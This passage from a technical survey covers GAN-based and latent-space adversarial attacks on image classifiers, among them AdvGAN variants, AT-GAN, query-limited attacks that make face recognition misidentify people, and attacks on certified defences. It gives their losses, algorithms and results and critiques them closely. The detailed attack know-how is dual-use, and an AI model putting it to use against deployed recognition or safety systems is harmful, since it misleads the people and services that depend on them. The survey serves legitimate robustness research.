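where c is the class that f assigns to the clean image and $q'_c$ is the probability that f still gives to c after the perturbation. At $q'_c$ = 0.9 the loss is 2.3, and at 0.1 it is only 0.1. This term by itself would allow G to map every z to the same effective pattern. The diversity term is there to stop that:

$$L_d = -\sum_{n=1}^{B} d\big(f(x_n + \delta_n),\ f(x_n + \delta_{n'})\big).$$

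To compute it, Mopuri and colleagues added one of B patterns to each of B images, then shuffled the patterns so that every image received a different one. They ran both batches through f. The distance d is the cosine distance between the two sets of class probabilities. Each image appears in both batches, so any difference between its two outputs must come from the patterns. G lowers the loss by making that difference larger.

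The total is $L_f + \lambda L_d$, with λ = 1 in the main experiments. Varying λ on ResNet-50 showed what variety costs:

| λ | Fooling rate | Number of labels that make up 95% of f's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.0% | 253 |
| 1 | 86.6% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.3% | 348 |

The last column favors the diversity term, since it counts f's predictions and the term directly rewards spreading those predictions out. It is weaker evidence of how different the patterns themselves are. Still, the loss in fooling rate at λ = 1 looks modest. With the same limit of 10, NAG's patterns averaged 77.6% on VGG-16 and 83.8% on VGG-19, against 83.7% and 80.1% for the single patterns of Poursaeed and colleagues. The amount of training data had a bigger effect than λ did. On ResNet-152, the fooling rate rose from 61.5% with 1,000 training images to 91.2% with 50,000.

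### Starting from the classifier's features

In 2019, Mangla and colleagues changed the generator's input again. They cited evidence that a network's internal features are easier to disturb than its input, and reasoned that an attack should start from those features. AdvGAN++ runs x through f as far as the last convolutional layer, joins the resulting features h(x) to a noise vector z, and passes both to G. The output is a complete image and not a perturbation, so G has to redraw x from its features. The loss is

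$$L = L_{\text{GAN}} + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[f_y(G(z \mid h(x)))\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x \|x - G(z \mid h(x))\|_2,$$

where $f_y$ is the probability that f gives to the true class. Lowering it makes the attack untargeted. The last term is a plain distance in place of AdvGAN's hinge, and it is the only one that ties the output to the particular image x.

With this design, an attacker needs the convolutional layers of the target model f every time the generator runs, so the attack is no longer semi-white-box, which was one of AdvGAN's advantages.

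| Target classifier | AdvGAN, as Xiao and colleagues published it | AdvGAN++ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model C | 98.3% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 94.7% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34 | 99.3% | 99.9% |

These gains are small, and the comparison favors AdvGAN++. AdvGAN's figures are for targeted attacks, while AdvGAN++ only has to cause some wrong label, which is easier. Mangla and colleagues also give no limit on pixel changes, whereas AdvGAN had to stay within one.

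The differences were larger when Mangla and colleagues made examples against an ordinary classifier and then tested them on a copy that had been trained on adversarial examples to resist them (adversarial training). On CIFAR-10, AdvGAN++ succeeded between 23.5% and 43.2% of the time, and AdvGAN between 13.9% and 29.5%. Their paper swaps AdvGAN's figures for two of the three defences, but AdvGAN++ leads in all nine comparisons with either ordering. The improvement may not come from the features, because AdvGAN++ also differs from AdvGAN in its output, size penalty and type of attack.

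### One generator for every target

AdvGAN needs a separate generator for each target class, so targeting every class in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, would mean training a hundred generators. *AI-GAN* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) removed this requirement by giving the generator G the target class t as a second input, alongside the image x. During training, t is a random wrong class, so G learns to produce a perturbation G(x, t) for any target. Bai, Zhao and colleagues expanded this paper in 2021 as *Towards Efficiently Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems*.

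They also gave the discriminator a second output. The first output separates clean images from perturbed ones, as in AdvGAN. The second predicts the true class, an idea from the AC-GAN, and it has to do so both for G's images and for images altered by a seven-step PGD attack. The discriminator maximises the sum of three log-probabilities,

$$\mathcal{L}_S + \mathcal{L}_{C(\text{adv})} + \mathcal{L}_{C(\text{pert})},$$

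for telling clean from perturbed, for classifying the PGD images correctly and for classifying G's images correctly. The generator maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \mathcal{L}_{D(\text{pert})} - \mathcal{L}_S,$$

so it gains when f assigns t to its image, when the discriminator's second output also assigns t, and when the first output cannot tell that the image is perturbed. Practice on PGD images makes the second output hard to fool, and the hope is that a generator forced to fool it will learn stronger perturbations.

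A risk is that the generator may make a hardened classifier read a 3 as an 8 by drawing something closer to an 8. A bound of 8/255 on a photograph leaves little room for such a change, but a bound of 0.3 on MNIST leaves plenty, and Bai and colleagues did not have people check whether the altered digits still matched their labels.

A single AI-GAN generator handled all ten target classes, with average success rates of 99.1% and 98.5% on two MNIST classifiers and, on CIFAR-10, 95.4% on ResNet-32 and 95.8% on Wide ResNet-34. Both versions of the AI-GAN paper swap AdvGAN's success rates on the two CIFAR-10 classifiers. With the rates AdvGAN's own paper published, AI-GAN is ahead by 0.7 points on ResNet-32 and behind by 3.5 on Wide ResNet-34, the reverse of what both versions report. AI-GAN's success rate on Wide ResNet-34 ranged from 88.9% to 98.9% depending on the target class.

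The design matched AdvGAN with a tenth of the generators and remained effective with more classes. Its attack success rate averaged 90.5% and 87.8% on two CIFAR-100 classifiers, and 92.9% on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. Neither version reports a run without the PGD attacker or the second output. Bai and colleagues also pretrained the first part of G on unlabelled images, which may have helped as much.

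### Building the perturbation in steps

All of these generators make one pass. PGD gains much of its strength over FGSM from repetition, so it is natural to run a generator repeatedly too, but AdvGAN copes badly with this. It treats each output as a fresh image and adds another full perturbation, and the total grows quickly. The design in *PAR-AdvGAN* (2025) trains the generator for repeated use. It is untargeted, and for each batch of images $x_0$ the algorithm takes T steps, with T = 10 in training:

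1. G receives the current image $x^{t-1}$ stacked with the original $x_0$, and outputs a further perturbation $P_t = G(x^{t-1}, x_0)$.
2. The new image is $x^t = \text{clip}(x^{t-1} + P_t)$.
3. The discriminator updates, using the least-squares loss.
4. G updates to reduce

$$(1 - D(x^t))^2 + \lambda_1 \|P_t\|_2 + \lambda_2 \|x^t - x_0\|_2 - \lambda_3 H(f(x^t), y).$$

The second term keeps each step small, and the third keeps the total change so far small. Having $x_0$ as an input lets G account for how much the image has already changed.

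The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs and compared the method with AdvGAN and seven gradient-based attacks. The seven were FGSM, PGD, BIM (FGSM repeated in small steps) and four variants meant to transfer better. MI-FGSM adds momentum, DI-FGSM varies the input at random, TI-FGSM smooths the gradient, and SINI-FGSM combines a different form of momentum with rescaled images. All the success rates are for classifiers other than the one used to make the examples. The table gives averages over seven or eight of these classifiers at three increasing perturbation sizes.

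| Classifier used in training | PAR-AdvGAN | AdvGAN | Best gradient-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 55.6 / 66.5 / 72.8% | 31.0 / 58.0 / 63.8% | 38.3 / 41.4 / 42.9% |
| Inception-v4 | 47.4 / 59.2 / 63.7% | 35.5 / 57.4 / 49.4% | 46.0 / 50.3 / 51.7% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 52.2 / 55.5 / 57.2% | 32.9 / 39.4 / 73.7% | 52.8 / 55.0 / 57.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 48.2 / 55.6 / 63.8% | 22.8 / 27.7 / 17.3% | 43.0 / 45.2 / 48.4% |
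| ViT-B/16 | 73.4 / 78.6 / 81.6% | 66.9 / 68.7 / 77.5% | 66.9 / 70.9 / 70.8% |

The sizes match only roughly within a row, and most fall between 8 and 13. They seem to measure the average change per pixel value, since FGSM with a limit of 9 has a size of 8.8.

PAR-AdvGAN usually performs best, most clearly when trained on Inception-v3 or ResNet-50. On Inception-ResNet-v2 it only ties with SINI-FGSM, and AdvGAN easily beats it at the largest perturbation size, though with a pixel limit of 28 against PAR-AdvGAN's 20. The AdvGAN baseline is unreliable elsewhere too. On ResNet-50 its rate is lower at the largest perturbation (17.3%) than at the smallest (22.8%), which suggests that training runs varied widely. In the ViT-B/16 row, its first figure and all eight results behind it are identical to DI-FGSM's, probably because of a copying error.

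PAR-AdvGAN's advantage over AdvGAN may not come from running the generator repeatedly. For the three Inception-type classifiers, the three perturbation sizes correspond to running the trained generator for one, two and three steps. PAR-AdvGAN's 55.6% success rate on Inception-v3 therefore comes from a single pass, as does AdvGAN's 31.0%. The gap could come from training the generator on its own intermediate outputs, from the extra distance terms, or from a looser pixel limit (16 against 10). More steps do raise the success rate, but they also enlarge the perturbation.

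PAR-AdvGAN has a clearer advantage in speed. Against Inception-v3, it produced 335.5 images a second, compared with 176.5 for FGSM and 5.5 for PGD. Against the larger Inception-ResNet-v2, it slowed only to 332.8, while FGSM dropped to 76.1 and PGD to 2.1. The gradient-based attacks slowed more because they have to run the classifier forwards and backwards for every image, which the trained generator doesn't need to do. These figures exclude the 60 epochs of training. The paper does not time AdvGAN, which also needs only a generator once trained and should be about as fast.

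## How is a trained GAN searched for complete inputs that fool a classifier?

In a latent search, the attacker leaves a trained GAN's weights alone and varies only the latent vector z, looking for a realistic image G(z) with

$$f(G(z)) \ne o(G(z)).$$

The search usually does not use the discriminator, whose influence is already in G's weights. The images stay realistic only while z stays in the region where G learned to generate good images. The attacker also cannot compute the true label o(G(z)), so every method needs a substitute for it.

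### Starting from a real image

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, start from a real image x and look for a nearby variant that changes the classifier's answer. They measure "nearby" in latent space, where a small step might thicken a pen stroke, instead of in pixels. An ordinary GAN only maps z to an image, so they also need a way back. After training a Wasserstein GAN, they train a second network, the inverter I, to minimise

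$$\mathbb{E}_x \|G(I(x)) - x\| + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathcal{L}(z,\ I(G(z)))\big].$$

The first term makes an image survive the trip to latent space and back. The second does the same for a latent vector ($\mathcal{L}$ is the $L_2$ distance for images, with λ = 1) and keeps the inverter's outputs close to the normal distribution that G knows. The adversarial example is then

$$x^* = G(z^*), \quad z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z} \|\tilde z - I(x)\| \ \text{ such that } \ f(G(\tilde z)) \ne f(x).$$

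The constraint compares two outputs of f and doesn't use the true label, so the method works on unlabelled data. Instead, the method assumes that a small step in latent space doesn't change the true class.

Zhao and colleagues solve the problem by sampling, which needs only f's labels. Their simpler algorithm, iterative stochastic search, works outwards:

1. Compute z′ = I(x) and set the radius r to 0.
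2. Draw N random vectors whose lengths lie between r and r + Δr, add each to z′, and run the results through G and f.
3. If no label changes, increase r by Δr and repeat step 2.
4. Otherwise, return the changed sample closest to z′.

The image experiments used N = 5,000 and Δr = 0.01, so each ring requires 5,000 queries, and reaching a distance of 1.24 takes about 620,000.

Their other algorithm, hybrid shrinking search, works inwards from a wide range (l, r], with l = 0 at the start:

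1. Draw N samples at distances between l and r.
2. If any sample changes the label, set r to the distance of the closest one and reset l to 0. If none does, move l halfway towards r, so that the next N samples cover the outer half more densely.
3. Repeat until the range is narrower than Δr.
4. Then search the thin ring just inside r. A success moves r in to the new sample and a failure moves r in by Δr. Stop after B failures in a row, or when r reaches zero, and return the closest sample found.

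This was about four times faster and gave similar results. Neither algorithm is guaranteed to find the nearest adversarial example, because all N samples from a ring can miss one that lies in it. The distance they return is therefore an upper bound on the distance to the nearest one.

### What the latent distance measures

Zhao and colleagues ran the faster search on 100 MNIST test images against a random forest of five decision trees, which has no gradients for FGSM or PGD to use, and LeNet, a small convolutional network. The average latent distance was 1.24 for the random forest and 1.61 for LeNet, and LeNet needed the larger change on 78% of the images. LeNet was also more accurate, at 98.7% against 90.5%. Across 80 neural networks of varying size and training, the more accurate ones also tended to need larger latent changes. Zhao and colleagues propose using the distance to compare classifiers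 without labelled data.

The correlation is useful, but it is not clearly a measure of robustness. The outward search continues until f's label changes, whether or not the new label is wrong. With a perfect classifier, it would continue until the 3 had really become an 8, and return that correctly labeled 8. A long distance can therefore mean that f's label stayed the same until the true label changed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that large latent changes sometimes produce images that look like another class. In their photographs of churches and towers, one change that switched f's label from "church" to "tower" replaced a tree with a tower, so the new label was arguably correct.

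Very short distances can also be misleading. If the inverter reconstructs x so badly that f already labels G(I(x)) differently from x, the search stops almost at once, and the changed label is partly due to the poor reconstruction.

### Sentences as latent vectors

Latent search has a clearer advantage on text, where any change to a word is perceptible and swapping words one at a time often breaks the grammar. Zhao and colleagues used an autoencoder to turn sentences of up to ten words into continuous codes, trained a GAN on the codes, and searched a 100-dimensional latent space.

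The main task was textual entailment, in which a classifier labels a hypothesis as following from a premise, contradicting it or doing neither. The search altered only the hypothesis. For a premise about a man grilling, one classifier correctly labeled "The man is walking his dog" a contradiction, but labeled the altered version, "The person is walking a dog", as following from the premise. Over 1,260 test sentences, the average latent distance was 0.12 for the weakest classifier (62.0% accuracy), 0.14 for the next (69.6%) and 0.26 for the strongest (89.0%).

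The labels are questionable here as well. For a premise about a man walking among large trees, the strongest classifier changed its answer from neutral to contradiction when the hypothesis went from "The man is lost in the woods" to "The man is lost in a bed", and many readers would agree with the new answer.

The same search also worked on Google Translate in October 2017. A translator has no classes, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the condition on f with a test of the output, such as whether the German translation dropped one of two English verbs. The search found "People sitting in a living room eating", whose translation made "eating" part of a compound noun.

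### Starting from noise

Song and colleagues' method doesn't start from an original input. They trained an AC-GAN, whose generator takes a class y as well as z, so the attacker can request a 3 and search for one that f classifies as an 8. The requested class y serves as the true label during the search, and people check the result afterwards.

Write $f_t$ for the probability that f gives to the target class t, and $c_y$ for the probability that the AC-GAN's own auxiliary classifier gives to y. The search minimises $\mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_2$, where

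$$\mathcal{L}_0 = -\log f_t(G(z,y)),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \max\big(|z_i - z_i^0| - \varepsilon,\ 0\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\log c_y(G(z,y)).$$

$\mathcal{L}_0$ is the misclassification loss. $\mathcal{L}_1$ is a soft limit, like AdvGAN's hinge, that keeps each of the m entries of z within about ε of a random starting vector $z^0$. It adds variety, because without it every search for a given class might end at the same image. $\mathcal{L}_2$ steers the search toward images that a second classifier still assigns to the intended class, in the hope that this classifier does not make the same mistakes as f.

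Song and colleagues set the auxiliary classifier's weight, λ₂, to zero in every MNIST run, so only the generator's conditioning on y kept a 3 looking like a 3. They set the weight to 100 for house numbers from Google Street View (SVHN) and celebrity faces (CelebA).

To generate one example, the attack draws $z^0$ from a normal distribution, sets z = $z^0$, and takes a fixed number of gradient steps on z (between 100 and 500, depending on the experiment). If f then outputs t, the attack keeps the image. Otherwise, it draws a new $z^0$ and starts again. The attack, unlike the sampling of Zhao and colleagues, needs gradients through f, so it is white-box.

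### PGD as a special case

Song and colleagues also tried letting the search add a little noise to the generated image. The noise-augmented generator is

$$G(z,y) + \varepsilon_{\text{attack}} \tanh(\tau),$$

where τ has the same shape as the image and the search adjusts z and τ together. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no pixel can move by more than $\varepsilon_{\text{attack}}$.

This version contains the ordinary perturbation attack. Replace the AC-GAN with a lookup table, so that z is a whole number and G(z, y) is simply the z-th test image of class y. Let λ₁ go to infinity, which pins z to its starting value, and set λ₂ to zero. Only τ can still change, and the problem becomes

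$$\min_{\tau}\ -\log f_t\big(x + \varepsilon_{\text{attack}} \tanh(\tau)\big)$$

for a fixed test image x. That is a targeted attack under an $L_\infty$ bound, with essentially the objective that FGSM and PGD pursue. The remaining difference is in how they enforce the bound, since PGD projects back into the allowed region and tanh never leaves it. Seen this way, a perturbation attack searches around a finite list of images, and a latent search replaces the list with everything the generator can draw.

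### Why should such examples exist?

Song and colleagues adapt the argument that Goodfellow and colleagues made about pixels, that many tiny changes add up when a network is almost linear. Take a classifier with two classes that decides by the sign of a score s, treat the generator and the classifier as one function of z, and suppose that this function is nearly linear:

$$s(G(z,y)) \approx w_g^\top z + b_g.$$

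The step $\delta_z = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_g)$ changes the score by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_{g,i}|$, which Song and colleagues simplify to ε·m. With 100 latent entries, an average absolute weight of 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the score changes by 5, although no entry of z changes by more than 0.1.

This explains why f's answer can flip. It does not explain why the true label stays put, and the argument simply assumes an ideal generator that draws class y whatever the value of z. For imperfect generators, Song and colleagues offer a second argument, based on the shapes of the two networks. A generator turns a short vector into a large image, while a classifier turns a large image into a few scores. For a random matrix W with m inputs, n outputs and independent entries no larger than K, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

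$$\frac{1}{n}\max_{\|\Delta x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|W \Delta x\|_1 \ \le\ \varepsilon K m + 4\varepsilon K \sqrt{\frac{m\,(m \log 2 + \log \frac{1}{\delta})}{n}}.$$

The left side is the average change per output, and its bound falls when there are fewer inputs or more outputs. A generator should therefore be more stable than a classifier, so when f's answer differs from the requested class, f is more likely to be wrong than the generator.

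The conclusion may well be right, but the argument for it is weak. Training makes the weights of real networks highly structured, not independent. An average over pixels is also a poor measure of identity, since closing two gaps turns a 3 into an 8 and leaves most of the image unchanged. The human labels are much better evidence.

### Results on defended classifiers

Song and colleagues targeted classifiers built to resist perturbations. Two of these had certified defences, one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and the other by Kolter and Wong. A certificate is a proof that no change of up to ε per pixel can alter the classifier's answer on a particular image. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, the proofs showed that such changes could succeed on at most 35.0% of images against the first defence and at most 5.8% against the second.

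For each digit, Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images, without added noise, that the classifier did not label as that digit. Their success rates were 86.6% and 88.8%. The rates were above 80% for most digits, but only 48.3% and 57.3% for 1s. A 1 is a single stroke, so there may be few ways to alter it that people will still accept as a 1.

They also ran targeted attacks on three adversarially trained classifiers, including the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. The last column gives PGD results for reference. For MNIST, it gives the best result on a public list of attacks.

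| Target classifier | Latent search | Latent search with noise | Perturbation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 85.2% | 85.0% | 10.4% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 84.2% | 91.6% | 59.9% |
| ResNet, CelebA | 91.1% | 86.7% | 20.5% |

The rates in these columns measure different things. The perturbation attack's rate is the share of a fixed set of test images on which it fools f. The latent search discards every start that fails to fool f, and its rate is the share of the remaining images that people assign to the intended class, so failed starts do not lower its rate. Song and colleagues add that the perturbation attacks were untargeted, which is easier, but had to stay within a small bound, which is harder, and say that the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

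The same care applies to the certificates. For an image x′ that has one, the guarantee is

$$\|x - x'\|_\infty \le 0.1 \ \Rightarrow\ f(x) = f(x').$$

A digit that the AC-GAN generates from noise will usually be further than 0.1 from every certified image, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The classifier can have a valid certificate for 94.2% of a dataset and still misclassify any number of new digits. Song and colleagues say that their result does not break the defence, because the threat is different. Larger perturbations also get past the certificates. PGD had a success rate of 86.0% against the first defence with ε = 0.31 and 83.5% against the second with ε = 0.2, though people picked out its images more easily.

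The attack undermines the idea that robustness inside small balls around known images carries over to the rest of $\mathcal{O}$. Robustness across the rest of $\mathcal{O}$ is more relevant for anyone whose attacker can make a new stop sign.

### Finer control with a style-based GAN

A step in the latent space of an AC-GAN can change many features of the image at once. StyleGAN, a later design for high-resolution images, separates these features better. It converts z into an intermediate vector and then into style variables that control each layer of the generator, and it adds separate noise variables for fine random detail. In a StyleGAN trained on bedrooms, the top layers determine the camera's viewpoint, the middle layers the furniture, and the bottom layers the colours and materials.

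Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, attack these variables directly. (Poursaeed also led the 2017 work on universal perturbations.) Write u for the style variables and η for the noise variables. Each step is

$$u^{(k+1)} = u^{(k)} - \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_u J(f(G(u^{(k)}, \eta)),\, t)\big),$$

where J is the classifier's loss, and η has a matching rule with its own step size. For an untargeted attack, t is the class that f considers least likely. This is FGSM repeated in latent space, with no bound on the change to the pixels. The search stops as soon as f is wrong.

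The search usually stops quickly. On LSUN, an image dataset of scenes and objects, untargeted attacks took an average of 6.8 steps through the style variables and 3.7 through the noise variables, while targeted attacks took 9.1 and 4.5. The step sizes differed between the two kinds of variable, so these counts do not show which kind the classifier is more vulnerable to. Style changes were more visible and sometimes added or removed objects.

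To start from a real photograph, the attacker first adjusts u and η until the generator's output resembles it. This optimisation replaces Zhao and colleagues' inverter. The approach also works against segmentation networks, which label every pixel. A related generator produces a scene from a map of each pixel's class, so the intended labels are already known. Ten steps of the attack cut a segmentation network's pixel accuracy from 67.9% to 2.7%.

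The accuracy of a classifier defended by randomised smoothing, a certified defence that works at the scale of ImageNet, fell from 63.1% on clean images to 21.7% on style-based examples and 37.8% on noise-based ones. The certificate covers only small $L_2$ changes, and Poursaeed and colleagues report large distances between their original and adversarial images, so their description of the defence as broken again goes too far.

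Poursaeed and colleagues found that adding their examples to the training data slightly raised accuracy on clean images, from 88.9% to 89.5% on LSUN and from 95.7% to 96.2% on high-resolution CelebA faces. Training on Song and colleagues' examples lowered it by 1.1 to 1.4 points on MNIST, SVHN and CelebA. Poursaeed and colleagues take this as a sign that their images lie closer to real data, and attribute the poorer quality of Song and colleagues' images to the requirement that two classifiers disagree. That explanation does not fit MNIST if they kept Song and colleagues' settings, which switched off the second classifier for that dataset. The comparison also mixes datasets, resolutions and generators, and Poursaeed and colleagues trained only on images that had fooled f within ten steps, which filters out the strangest ones.

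### Searching with few queries

Gradient searches need the classifier's weights, and Zhao and colleagues' sampling method can need hundreds of thousands of queries. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (Na, Ji and Kim, 2022) adapts HopSkipJump, an existing pixel-space attack, to the latent space of StyleGAN2. The attack makes at most 20,000 queries to a classifier that returns only its top label.

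Suppose the attacker wants a face-recognition system to identify a picture of Alice as Bob. An encoder turns a photograph of each into latent vectors, $w_{\text{src}}$ for Alice and $w_{\text{trg}}$ for Bob. The search begins at Bob, where the system already gives the desired answer, and solves

$$\min_{w}\ \|w - w_{\text{src}}\|_2 \ \text{ such that } \ f(G(w)) = \text{Bob}.$$

The attack moves towards Alice until it reaches the boundary where the label is about to change, which a binary search can locate. It then queries random points nearby, uses their labels to estimate which direction leads back into the region labelled Bob, takes a step that way, and moves towards Alice again. The system identifies every image the attack keeps as Bob, so the success rate is 100% by construction, and the meaningful measure is how much the final face looks like Alice.

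Na and colleagues measured this on a system that recognises 307 people, using LPIPS, the learned perceptual distance (lower is better).

| Queries | Latent search | HopSkipJump on pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.164 | 0.313 |
| 1,000 | 0.119 | 0.287 |
| 5,000 | 0.061 | 0.132 |
| 10,000 | 0.053 | 0.067 |
| 20,000 | 0.049 | 0.029 |

The latent search gets close to Alice much sooner than the pixel attack because it can change the shape of a face in one step, but then it stalls and the pixel attack overtakes it. The table also makes the latent search look better than it is. The pixel attack's score compares the result with the original photograph, while the latent search's score compares the result with the generator's reconstruction of the photograph and so leaves out any likeness the encoder lost.

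With permission, Na and colleagues also attacked a commercial service from Clarifai that recognises more than 10,000 celebrities. At the $0.001 a query they quote, a 20,000-query attack costs about $20. The average LPIPS was 0.125, noticeably worse than on their own system, but this is based on only five attempts.

Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, trace the stalling to reconstruction errors and to the small number of directions in a latent space. Their remedy uses an autoencoder in place of a GAN and adds only the latent change to the original image $x_0$:

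$$x = x_0 + G(z) - G(z_s), \quad z_s = E(x_0),$$

where E is the encoder. If z has not moved, x is exactly $x_0$, so reconstruction errors largely cancel. After 5,000 queries, the LPIPS distance was below 0.01. Khine and colleagues also argue that the formula doubles the number of dimensions available to the search, but for a given photograph $G(z_s)$ is fixed, and the formula only shifts the generator's set of images without enlarging it. The cancelled errors are the likelier reason for the gain. The price is that the attack perturbs an existing photograph again and no longer produces a complete new input.

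Evolutionary search is another way to avoid gradients. Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, keep a population of latent vectors for a conditional GAN, recombine and mutate the best ones, and repeat for 400 generations. The better of their two scoring functions on MNIST rewards a small gap between f's two highest probabilities and a low probability for the intended class. Up to 35% of the images were successful attacks on MNIST, and up to 75% on CIFAR-10. These are shares of all the images produced during the search, so they are not comparable with the rates of Song and colleagues. Rewarding a small gap also has a drawback, since a digit to which f assigns two classes similar probabilities may also be ambiguous to people.

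Latent search no longer requires a GAN. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches the latent space of the autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion.

### Mapping whole regions

The searches above look for individual examples, whereas *ATLAS-AL* (Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry, October 2026) tries to map the regions of latent space where a classifier f fails, using 650 queries for each pair of source and target classes. As in Song et al.'s work, a fixed conditional generator generates examples of the source class. Each latent vector's score is the margin from Carlini and Wagner's loss with its sign reversed, so it is positive when f picks the target. The attacker can compute this score from f's output probabilities alone, because the difference between f's raw scores for two classes equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities.

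The method, ATLAS, repeats a cycle:

1. Fit a statistical model, a Gaussian process, that predicts the score of any latent vector from the queries so far and reports how uncertain each prediction is.
2. Fit another model to the first one's errors on a held-out random sample, and subtract the predicted error.
3. Choose small regions to explore. Some lie where the corrected score is near zero, to trace the edge of the failure region, and others lie where it is probably positive, to collect examples from the interior.
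4. Query points in those regions and add the results to the data.

The correction in step 2 matters most in high dimensions. On a 100-dimensional test function with a known answer, the share of the target region that the model recognised rose from 0.2% to 20.3% when 50 of the 650 queries went to the held-out sample.

Gibson and colleagues compared ATLAS with random sampling and two query-based attacks, NES and SignHunter. They kept both attacks running after the first success. The results below are for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, over 20 pairs of classes. Evenness is 1 when the margins of the images found are spread uniformly from barely to strongly misclassified. Spacing is low when the images form tight clusters.

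| Method | Pairs with a success | Images found per pair | Evenness | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 100% | 203 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| NES | 95% | 283 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| SignHunter | 100% | 307 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| Random sampling | 85% | 11 | 0.36 | 0.87 |

ATLAS finds fewer images than SignHunter but a more varied set, and its lead over NES is slim. It had the best evenness on four of the five classifiers. On the fifth, an ordinary ImageNet classifier, NES had better evenness, and both NES and SignHunter succeeded on more pairs. BayesOpt, another attack, usually reached its first success sooner, so the extra complexity of ATLAS is useful mainly to someone who wants a survey of failures.

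Sampling latent vectors at random, with no search, produced a targeted error for 17 of the 20 pairs (last row of the table). This result deserves more attention than Gibson and colleagues give it. On an MNIST classifier with 99% accuracy, by contrast, random sampling found only about one image per pair. Some of the "adversarial" images are probably the ordinary mistakes that $\mathcal{A}_u$ also includes.

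The attack counts assume that each image still shows its source class. Gibson and colleagues did not have people label the images, so the size of each set is an upper limit on the number of real errors in it. They looked for patterns in the sets and found that an ImageNet classifier labelled stingrays as great white sharks when the picture showed open ocean, which suggests that it relies on the background. Some images that passed for goldfish had petals or feathers in place of fins.

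## Can a generator be trained so that every sample fools the classifier?

A latent search starts afresh for every image and discards the starting vectors that lead nowhere. Changing the generator's weights could avoid both costs, because a suitably trained generator would turn any latent vector into an adversarial example in one pass. Wang, He and Hopcroft (2019), in *AT-GAN*, write the goal as a generator $G_{\text{attack}}$ for which

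$$f(G_{\text{attack}}(z,y)) = y_t, \quad G_{\text{attack}}(z,y) \in \mathcal{S}_y, \quad y \ne y_t,$$

where $\mathcal{S}_y$ is the set of images whose true label is y. As in a latent search, each design needs a stand-in for the condition on the true label.

### AT-GAN's two stages

The first stage trains an ordinary conditional GAN. Wang and colleagues combine an AC-GAN with a Wasserstein critic and add a gradient penalty, which stops the critic's score from changing too sharply between real and generated images. The generator minimises

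$$-\mathbb{E}[D(G(z,y))] + \mathbb{E}[H(C(G(z,y)),\, y)],$$

where H is cross-entropy and C is an auxiliary classifier that learns only from real images. The target classifier f plays no part yet, and any other GAN that draws the data well would serve.

The second stage makes a copy of the finished generator. The original, $G_{\text{original}}$, stays fixed as a reference, while the copy, $G_{\text{attack}}$, trains against f, whose weights are also fixed. Both generators receive the same z and y, and the copy minimises $L = \alpha L_a + \beta L_d$, with

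$$L_a = H\big(f(G_{\text{attack}}(z,y)),\, y_t\big),$$

$$L_d = \big\|G_{\text{original}}(z,y) + P - G_{\text{attack}}(z,y)\big\|_2.$$

$L_a$ falls as f gives more probability to the target class. In an untargeted attack, the target is whichever wrong class f scores highest. $L_d$ keeps the new image near the one that the original generator produces from the same z. Wang and colleagues add Gaussian noise P, limited to 200 pixels and to 0.5 per pixel, to smooth the results.

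The MNIST experiments use α = 2 and β = 1. Raising f's probability for the target from 1% to 90% then lowers $\alpha L_a$ by 2 × ln 90 = 9.0. Ignoring the noise, this offsets an $L_2$ change of up to 9, slightly more than the 8.4 that PGD's usual pixel limit allows on MNIST.

The noise loosens the limit further. $G_{\text{attack}}$ does not receive P, so it cannot reproduce the noise. Suppose P is drawn afresh each time and has length 5. It will usually be nearly perpendicular to the generator's change to the original image, so a change of length d gives a loss of about $\sqrt{25 + d^2}$. Moving the image by 1 then adds only about 0.1 to the loss instead of 1, so small changes are barely penalized, much as they are below the threshold in AdvGAN's hinge loss.

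Wang and colleagues say the objective becomes similar to FGSM when α = 1 and β goes to infinity. That seems wrong, because only $L_d$ would then matter, and the copy would keep generating the original images.

### Realism without a discriminator

The second stage has no discriminator, so AT-GAN inherits its realism from the first generator, and only $L_d$ preserves it. If $G_{\text{original}}$ draws a smudged 5, $G_{\text{attack}}$ starts from the same smudged 5. If fine-tuning adds a stray mark, $L_d$ penalizes the mark by its size in pixels, not by how odd it looks.

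This makes AT-GAN more like a perturbation generator than its input suggests. The difference between the two generators' outputs is a perturbation of a synthetic image, with a soft limit on its size. One version of the paper gives the average distortion, apparently as an $L_2$ distance. On one classifier, the average was 4.4 to 5.0 for AT-GAN, depending on the defence, and 5.2 to 6.1 for PGD. AT-GAN's changes were no larger overall, though it could concentrate them in fewer pixels. Wang and colleagues argue that its images follow almost the same distribution as real data, but their proof holds only if the distance between the two generators' outputs shrinks towards zero.

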